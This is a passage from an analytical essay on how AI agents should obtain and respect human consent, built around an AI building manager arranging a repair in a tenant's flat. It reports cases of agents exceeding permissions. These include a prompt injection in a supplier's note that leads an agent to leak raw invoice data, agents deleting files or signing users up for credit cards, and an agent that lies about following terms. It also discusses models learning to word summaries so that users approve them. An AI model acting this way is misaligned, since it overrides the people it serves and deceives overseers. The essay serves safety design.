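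They also consider a looser standard, which requires only that the acceptable policies score higher than the unacceptable one. Setting *x* = *y* = −1 meets this standard, because "neither" scores 0, each single intrusion scores −1, and the double intrusion scores −2. But a manager that maximises this reward will never enter or read anything, although Ana permits either one alone, because the reward has to rank options that her consent leaves open. The manager could instead treat −1 as the lowest total it may reach, but it would then have to keep track of its total so far.

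These results apply to *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the restriction applies to rewards that are Markov in the same state space, so enlarging the states remains an option. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that *reward machines*, which add a small memory to the reward, can express some orderings of policies that Markov rewards cannot.

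Recording a yes-or-no fact about the past can double the number of states, so recording ten can multiply it by 1,024. The manager can limit this growth by recording only the facts that at least one of Ana's conditions depends on.

Real agents already run into this problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file's name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule. The paper's monitor therefore records which data each file came from, and classes a proposed action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

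They also asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 43.3% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%. Arranging the same facts around the combined effect of the steps gave 24.2%, but this last improvement was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In a separate test without volunteers, the monitor could block actions automatically, which cut one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

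### A million policies

A policy set can express "not both" even when the states record only the day and the temperature. There are four policies, and Ana's set contains three of them. A policy set can also reproduce any division between policies that an action set or an outcome set makes, by listing the policies on one side.

The list soon becomes unmanageable. If there are ten situations and the manager has four options in each, the number of deterministic policies is

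*4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.*

Ana would need about twelve days to judge every policy at one per second without stopping. An action set for the same ten situations needs only 10 × 4 = 40 answers. An eleventh situation would add four questions to the action set but quadruple the number of policies.

In practice, Ana would describe the permitted policies by a condition, as Manson's shopkeeper does with red apples. Computer scientists write such conditions in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences, such as "if anyone has entered, never read the records afterwards". When nothing happens by chance, one such language, linear temporal logic, can only sort policies into two classes, so it cannot rank three or more. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms* counts this as a weakness, but it doesn't matter for consent, because the manager needs to know only which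 policies Ana permits.

Even a policy set can't express more than its policies do. Ana may want the manager's access to her records to depend on whether the technician turns up on day 1. A policy whose only inputs are the day and the temperature can't do this. The state must also record the technician's visit before she can include such a policy in the set.

Policy sets are also hard to check afterwards. Suppose two policies differ only if a pipe bursts, when both have the technician mend it but the second also has him search Ana's desk. She can permit the first policy and exclude the second, but if no pipe bursts, the building's log will be the same under both. Somebody would have to inspect the manager's program to find out which policy it was following. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* has a parallel case, in which no Markov reward can rank one policy above another because they differ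 only in a state that neither reaches. With an action set, the manager can check each action as it comes up, and Ana can check the log against the same list.

### What happens to anything left out

If Ana writes an action set and forgets about the master key, no pair in the set uses the key, so entering with it stays forbidden. If she writes an outcome set whose end states do not record entry, the same oversight makes entering with the key permissible. Unlike an action set, an outcome set therefore allows means she didn't think of, which is why the oven plan was permitted.

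Logicians distinguish two kinds of permission that correspond to these defaults. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) defines an act as *weakly* permitted if no obligation forbids it. An act can be *strongly* permitted in more than one way, one of which is that an explicit rule permits it. An action set gives strong permission to each pair it contains. An outcome set treats any method its end states don't mention as if it were weakly permitted. But Ana's rights already forbid people to enter her home, so entry is not even weakly permitted until she consents. Reading an outcome set as consent to the entry therefore amounts to accepting the *any means* closure principle.

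A policy set forbids every policy it omits, so a new option can make it badly out of date. If the manager gains a fifth option in each of the ten situations, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 policies. Ana's old list omits the 8.7 million or so new ones, so they are all forbidden, including many that she would like.

An action set is the safest of the three for Ana, but only if it describes actions finely enough. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, criticise agent software that lets a user choose "Always Allow" for a whole tool. A user who permits a file-search tool in order to find a price list has also permitted a search of her entire home directory, because the software treats both as the same action. The fault in this action set is that one of its entries is too broad.

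Their own system, ConLeash, describes each use of a tool by where its data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are, and what effects the use has. When the user permits one use, she chooses how far the permission extends, for example to everything in one folder. ConLeash then allows later uses inside that boundary, blocks anything that breaks a rule she has set, and asks her about the rest. Asking is a third default, suited to acts she might welcome but has not considered. On 984 recorded sequences of tool use, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of the calls that exceeded the user's permission. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 boundary crossings, or 95.5%. However, its four features do not include purpose, so it can fail to distinguish reading a file to answer a customer from reading it out of curiosity.

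### The model of Apeiron and colleagues

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller formal model, which software agents can use to request and track consent. In this model, people have *sovereignty* over their bodies, their goods and what they know, and norms protect it. Consent is an action that removes the normative consequences of infringing such a norm for a purpose and under certain conditions.

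The model has a set of agents, the resources that belong to each, and a set *L* of norms that apply to everyone. An action is a pair ⟨*p*, *r*⟩, where *p* is the set of effects that the action makes true and *r* is the resource it needs or affects. A *consent instance* has five parts:

*⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩*

*G* is the consent-giver, *R* is the consent-receiver, *N* is the set of norms they have agreed on, *g* is *R*'s stated goal, and *t* is the action that needs consent.

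*N* normally includes an *authorisation* and a *commitment*. The authorisation ⟨*G*, *R*, *c*, ⟨*p*, *r*⟩⟩ lets *R* perform the action while condition *c* holds, and *c* specifies when the permission begins and expires. The commitment ⟨*R*, *G*, *p*, *g*⟩ binds *R* to achieve the stated goal once the action's effects are true. The parties can add other norms. For example, someone who borrows a car to move house might agree not to park it outside the old house. If *G* offers consent without being asked, the instance may have no commitment.

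An authorisation is an action set expressed as a condition, since it permits the same action in every state where *c* holds. The commitment adds an outcome that *R* must bring about. *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) explains that the model specifies only the authorised action and the goal, so that the agent can adapt the steps in between.

The model can also express "either, but not both". A state consists of propositions that are true or false, and the effects of an action become true when an agent performs it, so the state records some of the past. Ana can authorise entry on the condition that nobody has read her records, and authorise reading them on the condition that nobody has entered. Counting is more awkward, because a limit of three visits needs a separate proposition for each visit.

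Four algorithms put the model to work:

1. **Finding out whether consent is needed.** The agent looks up who owns the resource. If the agent owns it, or if *L* already contains an authorisation for the action, it doesn't need to ask. Otherwise the algorithm names the owner.
2. **Asking for consent.** The agent opens a consent instance, states a goal and negotiates with the owner. If they agree, the instance becomes active with the norms they settled on.
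3. **Deciding whether to act.** The agent runs the first two algorithms in turn. If it obtains consent, it adds the new norms to *L*. If not, it learns that it lacks consent for the action.
4. **Monitoring.** The agent checks each active instance to see whether the permission has expired, whether anyone has broken or fulfilled the agreed norms, and whether anyone has withdrawn.

### Facebook's tag suggestions

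Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to Case 122 in the AI Incident Database. The first version of Facebook's Tag Suggestions suggested to users whose faces appeared in a photo. Facebook allegedly stored biometric data from the photos without consent, violating the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act.

In the model, the user owns the photo and the account. *L* forbids Facebook to scan the photo, to store biometric data from it, or to delete the account. The user then authorises one of these actions:

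*⟨user, Facebook, photo uploaded and account not deleted, ⟨photo scanned, photo⟩⟩*

Facebook commits to suggesting a tag once it has scanned the photo. No authorisation includes the action ⟨biometric data stored, photo⟩, so the original prohibition still applies, and Facebook violates that prohibition if it stores the data. The user's consent to the scan does not cover storing the data, even though both actions use the same photo.

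A consent instance is always in one of seven states. Negotiating and Active can lead to other states, and the remaining five are final.

| State | Meaning | In the Facebook case |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties have not settled the norms | Facebook asks to scan a photo in order to suggest tags and collect biometric data |
| Deferred | They fail to agree | The user refuses the collection of biometric data, and Facebook rejects that condition |
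| Active | They have agreed, and the norms apply | Facebook accepts that it may scan the photo only to suggest tags |
| Unrealised | The permission expires before the consent-receiver uses it | The user deletes the account before Facebook scans the photo |
| Renegotiate | One party withdraws | The user changes a setting before the scan |
| Honoured | The agreed norms have all been kept | Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data |
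| Violated | Somebody has broken at least one agreed norm | Facebook scans the photo but doesn't suggest a tag |

### Hidden effects and broken promises

The model gives the right result in the Facebook case because scanning and storing appear as separate actions. Suppose Facebook used a single program that scanned each photo and also saved a description of every face. If *p* listed both effects, running the program would be a different action from the one the user authorised, and Facebook would need further consent. If *p* listed only "photo scanned", the authorisation would cover the program, and the saved data would not appear in the state. The model therefore depends on the list of effects being complete. Facebook is the party most likely to know the effects, but it also has a reason to keep the list short.

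A similar problem arises with owners, because each action has one resource and each resource has one owner. Diverting heat under Plan 3 uses Ana's records and takes Ben's heat. If the manager lists these as two actions, the first algorithm requires it to ask Ana about one and Ben about the other. If it lists a single action, opening a valve, the resource is the valve. The landlord owns the valve, so the algorithm does not require the manager to ask anyone.

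The last row of the table raises another difficulty. Facebook had permission to scan the photo and scanned it, so it seems odd to say that Facebook violated the user's consent by not suggesting a tag. That looks more like a broken promise. Similarly, if a technician came to Ana's flat at the time she confirmed, worked carefully and found that he couldn't mend the pump, the model would put her consent in the same state as if he had let himself in at midnight. Apeiron and colleagues could answer that *N* is an agreement with two parts, and that one can check which part failed. That is true, but the difference is too important to leave to a separate check, because only the midnight visit would be an entry without permission. In a doctoral paper, Apeiron plans to define levels of severity for violations. That would not be enough, since a broken promise can be more serious than a trivial trespass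 without being a trespass.

If we follow the monitoring algorithm literally, it can also record a violation too early. A commitment counts as violated when its condition is true and its goal is not. If the monitor checks after the photo has been scanned but before it has been tagged, it will record a violation, and since Violated is a final state, a tag one second later won't change it. Giving the commitment a deadline would solve this.

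A more important problem is that the monitor checks only the norms in *N*. In the worked case, *N* contains the authorisation to scan and the commitment to suggest a tag. If Facebook scans the photo, stores the biometric data and suggests a tag, it complies with both norms, so the monitor would mark the consent as Honoured even though Facebook had broken the prohibition on storage in *L*. Apeiron and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because their own example of honoured consent specifies that Facebook stores no biometric data. The parties can add a prohibition on storage to *N*, but then they have to think of it in advance, which the prohibition in *L* was supposed to make unnecessary. It would be simpler for the monitor to check *L* as well.

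A formal definition can also ignore purposes. Apeiron and colleagues say that changing the goal of a consent instance creates a new consent. But the first algorithm checks only for an existing authorisation of the same action, whatever the goal. Suppose the user has let Facebook scan a photo to suggest tags, and Facebook later wants to scan it to choose advertisements. Under the algorithm, Facebook would not ask, because the user has already authorised the scan.

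Most of these faults are easy to fix. It is harder to establish whether people would agree with the model's verdicts. Apeiron and colleagues report no user study, and they list user studies and integration with a working system as the main remaining work. The doctoral paper proposes comparing the model with human intuitions about consent. *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis, tests the model in simulations with three kinds of agent and examines whether large language models can reason with it. Simulations can show how agents behave when they follow the rules, but not whether a user would accept that Facebook had honoured her consent.

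### Singh's criteria

Three years earlier, in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) complained that AI researchers used consent without any way to represent or reason about it. He especially criticized "notice and choice", the practice of telling users what will happen to their data and asking them to agree. People accept whatever terms they see, he said, because the terms are complex and they have no power to negotiate. He also noted that most writing on consent is about judging an act afterward, as a court does, whereas an agent has to decide beforehand whether it may act.

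Singh sets out a research programme and criteria for valid consent, but no formal model. He groups the criteria under three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Under the objective standard, the consent must be visible and free from coercion. Under the subjective standard, the person must have the capacity to consent, intend to consent, pay attention, and have true and complete beliefs. Under the practical standard, she must meet legal requirements such as a minimum age, and the other party must not dominate or mislead her.

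The model of Apeiron and colleagues carries out part of this programme. Its first three algorithms look ahead, as Singh wanted, but a consent instance cannot record most of his criteria. If the owner of the prize motorbike signs the form under threat of death, the instance still becomes active, because the two parties have agreed on norms. The model deals with the scope of consent and assumes the consent is valid. Singh's criteria address validity but give no way to work out which actions a valid consent covers. The case of the Scottish syringe shows that his demand for complete beliefs is also too strong.

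### Anumati

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a system for agents that use one another's services. An agent that uses a service accepts the service's terms on a person's behalf, and Kadaboina points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law, can bind that person to a contract they don't know about. Kadaboina had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records proved that users had agreed to the terms, but not that they had understood or followed them.

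Anumati keeps three kinds of record. A *policy document* sets out the service's terms in separate clauses, each a permission, a prohibition or an obligation. ("Policy" here means terms of use, not a rule for every situation.) In a *consent record*, the calling agent must state whether it understands each clause and whether it disputes it. An *adherence event* records, for each attempted action, the clause that the agent considered, its decision and its reasons. An agent may accept some clauses and dispute others, in which case the service withholds the functions that the disputed clauses govern. The agent must consent again if the terms or its own model, tools or settings change.

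In a demonstration of Anumati, a marketing agent accepted terms that prohibited combining customers' data to profile their behaviour. When the agent then tried to analyse a dataset for that purpose, Anumati blocked the attempt and cited the clause. The agent tried again, giving statistical analysis as its purpose, and Anumati allowed it. Anumati thus checks the stated purpose each time, which the first algorithm of Apeiron and colleagues does not do.

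Kadaboina also used a program to check an abstract version of the system within fixed limits on its size. The program confirmed, among other properties, that no agent can use a service without a record of consent. The records may still be false, because the agent itself reports what it has understood and why it acted. Kadaboina accepts that a malicious agent could claim to understand a prohibition and then break it.

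Much of what Anumati calls consent is acceptance of duties, like the contractor's, rather than permissive consent. But the same records would also be useful to someone who gives permission. Each time the manager sent a technician into Ana's flat, it could log which version of her rule was in force and which sentence it relied on. If it logged "a pipe has burst" on a day when no pipe had burst, Ana could dispute that specific entry.

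The log would protect Ana less well if the manager only had to show that no clause forbade its action. In the demonstration, the terms were three prohibitions, and the statistical analysis went ahead because none of them applied to it. An agent that must address every clause can't ignore one, but it may still do something that no clause mentions. If Ana's rule prohibited only unannounced visits and sharing her records, the manager could switch on her oven and log that it had considered both clauses.

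## Coarse human agreements and detailed machine plans

Ana told the manager, "Yes, get my heating working by Friday evening." The manager has to turn this into specific steps, which will have many features she never mentioned.

We can state the mismatch exactly. Let *D* be the set of plans that fit what a person said, and let *A* be the set of plans in *D* that she would accept if someone showed them to her in full. Nearly always,

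*A ⊂ D*

which means that some plans fit her words even though she would reject them. A planner that checks only her words may choose one of those.

The wider the gap between *D* and *A*, the more often a planner will do what a person said and still leave them with a complaint. But *A* is different from Ana's consent set, because people can permit things they would have refused if they had known more. A plan that Ana would have accepted may also wrong her if nobody asked.

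### Twelve steps to a warm flat

Suppose the manager chooses a detailed version of Plan 2. In the table, a step touches a person's right if it would ordinarily wrong them unless they agreed to it.

| Step | Whose right it touches |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the boiler's fault log | Nobody's |
| 2. Read this week's temperatures from the sensor in Ana's living room | Ana's, over information about her home |
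| 3. Order a valve | Nobody's |
| 4. Find a free hour in the technician's calendar | Nobody's |
| 5. Check the front-door log to see when Ana is usually out | Ana's, over information about her movements |
| 6. Copy the key to Ana's flat for the technician | Ana's, over who can enter her home |
| 7. Turn off the hot water to Ana's and Ben's flats for an hour | Ana's and Ben's, under their leases |
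| 8. Send the technician in while Ana is at work | Ana's, over her home |
| 9. Move her bookcase away from the radiator | Ana's, over her belongings |
| 10. Fit the valve | Nobody's |
| 11. Run the pump at full speed to clear the air | Nobody's |
| 12. Tell Ana that the heating works | Nobody's |

Some of these entries depend on the leases, which may already let the landlord turn off the hot water for repairs. But suppose all six marked steps touch a right, and the manager could replace each with one alternative, such as asking Ana when she will be out instead of checking the door log. It could then choose from up to 2⁶ = 64 plans. All of them fit her sentence, but she would probably accept some and reject others.

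### Why more detail is a poor guide

The size of a step doesn't determine whether it needs consent. Copying Ana's key takes two minutes and costs almost nothing, but it needs her consent because it lets the technician enter her home whenever he likes. Fitting the valve takes an hour, and we could divide it into a hundred smaller steps, down to each turn of the spanner, without finding one that needs her agreement.

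A rule based on size therefore picks out the wrong steps. If the landlord told the manager to ask about anything that costs more than £50 or takes more than half an hour, the manager might ask Ana about the valve but not about the key.

The number of steps also depends on who is counting, since the manager could record the key and the visit as a single step, "arrange access". And two steps can matter more in combination. Looking up when Ana is out is a fairly minor intrusion, but more alarming in a plan that also includes copying her key, because a burglar would want both the key and her schedule.

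Hurd's test works better because it identifies kinds of act that ordinarily need consent, and it picks out the key however finely we divide the plan. But someone still has to apply it to every step and then decide what to do about the steps it picks out.

### Asking at every step

An agent can stop before each action and let the user allow or refuse it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. Four of the five products relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and users could not approve anything in advance. The products' usual alternative to frequent prompts was an automated reviewer that gave users little insight or control.

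Frequent prompts make people stop reading. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate does not prove carelessness. A study provides a better test: 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

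Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not risking their own work, and people may be more careful with their own files. But that does not explain the decline, because this was already true at the start of each session.

Some people respond to the prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80 reports, users had allowed every action without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script. On O'Neill's account of consent, someone who agrees to "run the setup script" has not agreed to "delete my photographs", even if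 the script deletes them.

Clearer prompts don't remove the difficulty. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent for a day of errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The 34 participants who had to decide about every action approved 96 of 238 extra actions, or 40.3%. Their decisions varied with the action, as 30 let the agent ring the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

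Yan counts every extra action that goes ahead as a failure of protection, but the user may have consented to it. Someone who reads "call the airport to confirm the flight" and taps "allow" has permitted the call, even though her original request did not. The approvals are a problem only if people gave them without reading or understanding the prompt, and Yan's study can't show how often that happened. Hardly anyone would knowingly allow the dangerous command in Anthropic's study, so most approvals of it were probably mistakes.

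The manager can normally rely on Ana's answer to a clear question about her key, even if she taps "allow" without reading it. But the landlord should not be able to gain permission by tiring her with prompts. Suppose the manager's designers know that tenants stop reading after fifty prompts, and the question about the key is the sixtieth. Under the Due Diligence Principle, their knowledge makes her tap weaker evidence of what she meant to permit.

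### Approving a summary

The manager could instead send Ana a short summary of the whole plan and ask for a single answer. People seem to examine plans more closely than individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is imperfect, because a programmer may reject a plan for being badly designed rather than for going too far. Still, users who reject 39% of plans are not approving them automatically.

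The trouble is that whoever writes the summary chooses the description. Here are two summaries of the twelve steps:

- "A technician will replace a faulty valve on Thursday morning. Your heating should be on by noon."
- "I will find out when you are usually out, copy your key and send someone in while you are at work. He will move your bookcase."

Both summaries are accurate, but Ana might say yes to one and no to the other. The landlord has a reason to prefer the wording that gets a yes, and a language model rewarded for approvals in training could learn to produce such wording without anyone intending it. Even if Ana said yes to the first summary, it would also be unclear whether she had permitted the copied key.

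A summary should therefore list every step that affects a right, however small, before anything else. This would make the manager's message less pleasant to read, but not much longer, since Ana doesn't need to hear about the pump. The manager would still have to recognise which steps affect a right.

The timing of disclosure matters too. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) gives the example of an agent that, while booking a flight, signs the user up for a credit card to get her a better deal. The paper suggests that agents could summarise significant changes after making them, but that they will need to mention some side effects beforehand so that the user can step in. The credit card is surely one of these. A report afterwards would help the user cancel the card, but she still would not have agreed to it.

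### Forbidding whatever she did not mention

A stricter manager could treat every step that affects a right as forbidden unless Ana has mentioned it, and look for a plan that avoids all such steps. An outcome set has the opposite default.

The rule protects Ana well, but she may get no heating, because she did not mention entry and nobody can replace the valve from outside her flat. An exception for known necessary means would allow a visit, but the manager would still have to ask her for a time.

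Somebody also has to recognise the forbidden steps, which is hard to automate. Yan built a program that uses the name and description of each of an agent's tools to classify whether the tool can spend money, delete something and so on. In a simulation in which the user had forbidden one kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform it, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the program referred uncertain cases to the user, the misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. An automated check can also misjudge what an instruction covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that treats whatever the user did not authorise as unauthorised, and reports that it missed most of the dangerous actions it let through because it took a vague instruction, such as "Clean up the PR", to authorise more than it did.

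People rarely choose flat prohibitions for themselves. In Yan's study, one group of 35 people set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Ten of the "never" rules concerned private information.

The "ask" rules did not make people more restrictive when the questions came. This group approved 133 of the 199 extra actions they were asked about (66.8%), compared with 40.3% in the group that decided about everything. We should be cautious about the difference because people who had written "never" did not see the corresponding prompts, and Yan assigned the last recruits to this group without randomising. But the rules show that most people wanted to keep the decision open, and a planner that forbids everything unmentioned takes that decision away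 from them. Forbidding is a better default when the person cannot be reached before the step has to happen and nothing urgent is at stake.

### Asking only about what is unknown

A planner can combine the last approach with a few well-chosen questions. Zhang, Durfee and Singh worked out how to choose them in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would make dirty. On other routes it would have to move a box that may contain something fragile, or open a door that the user may want closed.

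The method describes the world by its *features*, such as whether the carpet is clean or the door is open, and sorts them into three groups. The robot may change *free* features and must not change *locked* ones. The user may or may not mind changes to *unknown* features, so the robot treats them as locked until the user says whether they may change. Locked features must stay unchanged throughout the route, so the robot can't open a forbidden door and close it behind itself.

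The robot then chooses its questions in two stages:

1. It finds the *relevant* features. These are the unknown features that its best plan would change under at least one possible set of answers. In the example, the carpet, one door and two boxes are relevant. Another box and another door are out of the way, so the robot would leave them alone whatever the user said, and has no reason to ask about them.
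2. It may ask one question about at most *k* features. For each possible question *Q*, it works out how much better a different question could have been:

*regret(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]*

Here *C* is the set of features the user would actually allow the robot to change, and *u* is the value of the best plan the robot can safely follow once it has her answers. The robot asks the question with the smallest regret.

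Ana's case can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the manager wants to save the landlord money and may ask about two features. Plan 1 is safe, because nobody comes in until Ana confirms a time. Compared with Plan 1:

- sending a technician in with a key while she is out saves £30;
- doing that and also moving her bookcase saves £50;
- reading a year of her sensor records, and correcting the fault remotely, saves £40;
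- warming the flat with her oven costs an extra £20.

The manager can use only one of these plans. The oven is irrelevant because Plan 1 is always cheaper. That leaves questions about the key, the bookcase and the records, which can be paired in three ways.

| The manager asks about | The answers that make this pair look worst | Saving with the best other pair | Saving with this pair | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
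| Key and records | Ana would allow the key and the bookcase only | £50 | £30 | £20 |
| Key and bookcase | Ana would allow the records only | £40 | £0 | £40 |
| Bookcase and records | Ana would allow the key and the bookcase only | £50 | £0 | £50 |

The manager asks about the key and the records, even though the most profitable plan uses the bookcase. Nobody has asked about moving the bookcase, so nobody may move it. The landlord may lose £20 as a result, but Ana keeps all her rights even though she has fewer questions to answer.

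This is the most promising of the four approaches. It spares Ana questions whose answers could not change the plan, and it still protects her if the manager chooses its questions badly. But the manager's aim determines which questions are worth asking. If the manager counted the hours Ana spends in the cold instead of the landlord's money, it might ask her different questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a small grid with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when many features were relevant and it could ask few questions. No people answered the questions, so the tests could not show whether users would understand them.

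Applying the method to consent raises three problems. First, it assumes that one user can unlock every feature, but Ana cannot unlock Ben's hot water, so the list of features would have to record whose permission each change needs. Second, some intrusions change nothing in the flat. Reading Ana's records does not alter them, so somebody would have to add a feature for whether the manager has read them. Third, the method assumes that the robot's model of its surroundings is complete. If the model leaves out the carpet's cleanliness, the robot will walk across the carpet rather than treat its cleanliness as unknown.

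### What followed the 2018 method

The 2018 question is mainly about improving on a safe plan the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same three authors, considers a robot that has no safe plan. The robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. This is closer to Ana's situation under the strict rule, where no repair was possible until she said something about entry. A proof that no safe plan exists would also be useful, because the manager could then tell her that it cannot meet her deadline on her terms.

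Later work dealt with incomplete models. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model does not include that effect. The paper proposes learning from the user's feedback, or changing the surroundings so that the damage can't happen. For Ana, the second idea might mean fitting the key-copying machine with a lock that only a person can open. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system that varies the form of its questions with the situation, and tests this in four simulated settings.

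A more basic problem with agents built on language models is that they may not ask at all. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared several ways of training such agents on examples of actions they should not take. In some of the tests, it was unclear which contact the user meant, and no version of the agent learned to ask rather than guess. The paper concludes, in line with earlier research, that agents also need examples of good questions. The 2018 robot did not have this problem because its designers had programmed it to treat what it didn't know as forbidden.

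*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied what influences people's permission decisions, to help design systems that make those decisions for them. Good predictions could help the manager choose which questions to ask first, but they can't replace Ana's answer, just as the surgeon's prediction about the nose couldn't replace his patient's answer.

### Retries, other agents and bystanders

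All four approaches are easiest to apply to a plan that one agent makes for one person and then follows. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where thirty experts discussed what happens when one request sets off a chain of actions by several services and agents. The workshop identified problems and research directions but did not test solutions.

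In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to book a table at a restaurant. The agent gives her address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and it tries another. The first restaurant still has her address, although she will not eat there. The summary "I will book you a table and share your address with the restaurant" would have been misleading, because the agent was following a policy of trying restaurants until one accepted. The agent should have either told her how many restaurants might receive her address or withheld it until a restaurant had a table.

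Withdrawing consent is also harder when several agents are involved. A user may change her mind while another agent, which has not received the message, carries on. Her permission has ended even if that agent has no way to know. Whoever set up the chain should make sure that a withdrawal reaches every agent in it. According to Michael and Roesner, commercial agents let users change their permissions over time, but research proposals have largely overlooked this.

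Jenkins and colleagues reject asking the user about every decision, because people have learned from cookie banners to click without thinking. They suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask only when it departs from the expected path, though they say nobody yet knows where to set the threshold. This works better for plans the user has seen than for paths the agent has only predicted. A manager that always copies keys, for example, would not ask before copying Ana's, because copying them would be on its expected path. For the most sensitive decisions, Jenkins and colleagues propose requiring the user to prove her identity, or adding fixed software checks that the agent cannot reason its way around.

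They also ask whose consent governs effects on *bystanders*, people affected by an agent they have never dealt with. Ben is a bystander when his hot water goes off. None of the four approaches helps him if the manager directs all its questions and summaries to Ana. Unless his lease permits the interruption, the manager has to ask him too, and in a building with fifty flats it could have to ask many people who gain nothing from the repair. This is a reason to cover common interruptions in the leases, where each tenant can see what they are agreeing to.

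Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that AI creates a "consent gap". They write about personal data and what generative systems produce from it, rather than about agents' actions. In one example, an actor lets a company use recordings of his voice for audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could also make his voice deliver hate speech or endorse a politician. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible, because nobody can foresee everything such a system might generate.

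That conclusion is too strong, because consent to uses that nobody can list in advance still has limits, as with the borrowed car. The actor who permitted audiobooks has not permitted hate speech, even if he never thought of it, but he has no way to stop a system from going beyond his permission. Pistilli and Trevelin are more persuasive about withdrawal. Once a company has trained a model on someone's data, it is very hard to remove the data's influence, so withdrawing consent may change little. Similarly, if the manager has learned from Ana's sensor records when she goes out, deleting the records may not delete what it has learned.

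### The driverless taxi

There is still a good case for leaving the means to the system. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) point out that people often can't specify every step of a task in advance, especially when conditions are uncertain. An AI agent lets them set a goal and some constraints and leave the rest to it. A driverless taxi would be no use to the general public if passengers had to specify every action of the trip. It also has to avoid accidents in a fraction of a second, with no time to consult anyone. Chai and Railton acknowledge that this autonomy reduces human control and creates risks.

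The taxi passenger and Ana both name a result and leave the method open. But the passenger knows roughly what a taxi will do, because taxis have been around for a century. She has agreed to the ride, and choosing between two ordinary roads breaches no further right of hers. She is also in the car, so she can see where it is going and tell it to stop, whereas Ana is at work when the technician arrives.

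Other people's rights are also easier to handle in the taxi case. The passenger can't authorize the taxi to drive through a stranger's garden, but she doesn't need to think about that because traffic law already limits where it may go. Pedestrians haven't consented to her journey, and they don't have to as long as the taxi follows the rules that apply to every driver. A building manager has no comparable rules for when it may move heat from one tenant to another or search the door log.

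The two systems differ most in what they can do. A taxi that can only steer, accelerate and brake has few ways of reaching the airport that would surprise its passenger. If it could also read her messages to check whether she was in a hurry, or sell her location to a shop to lower her fare, she would be in much the same position as Ana. The landlord could make Ana's case more like the ordinary taxi by giving the manager fewer powers. A manager that cannot copy keys or read a year of sensor records has fewer plans to choose from, and can book a technician without asking her about either.
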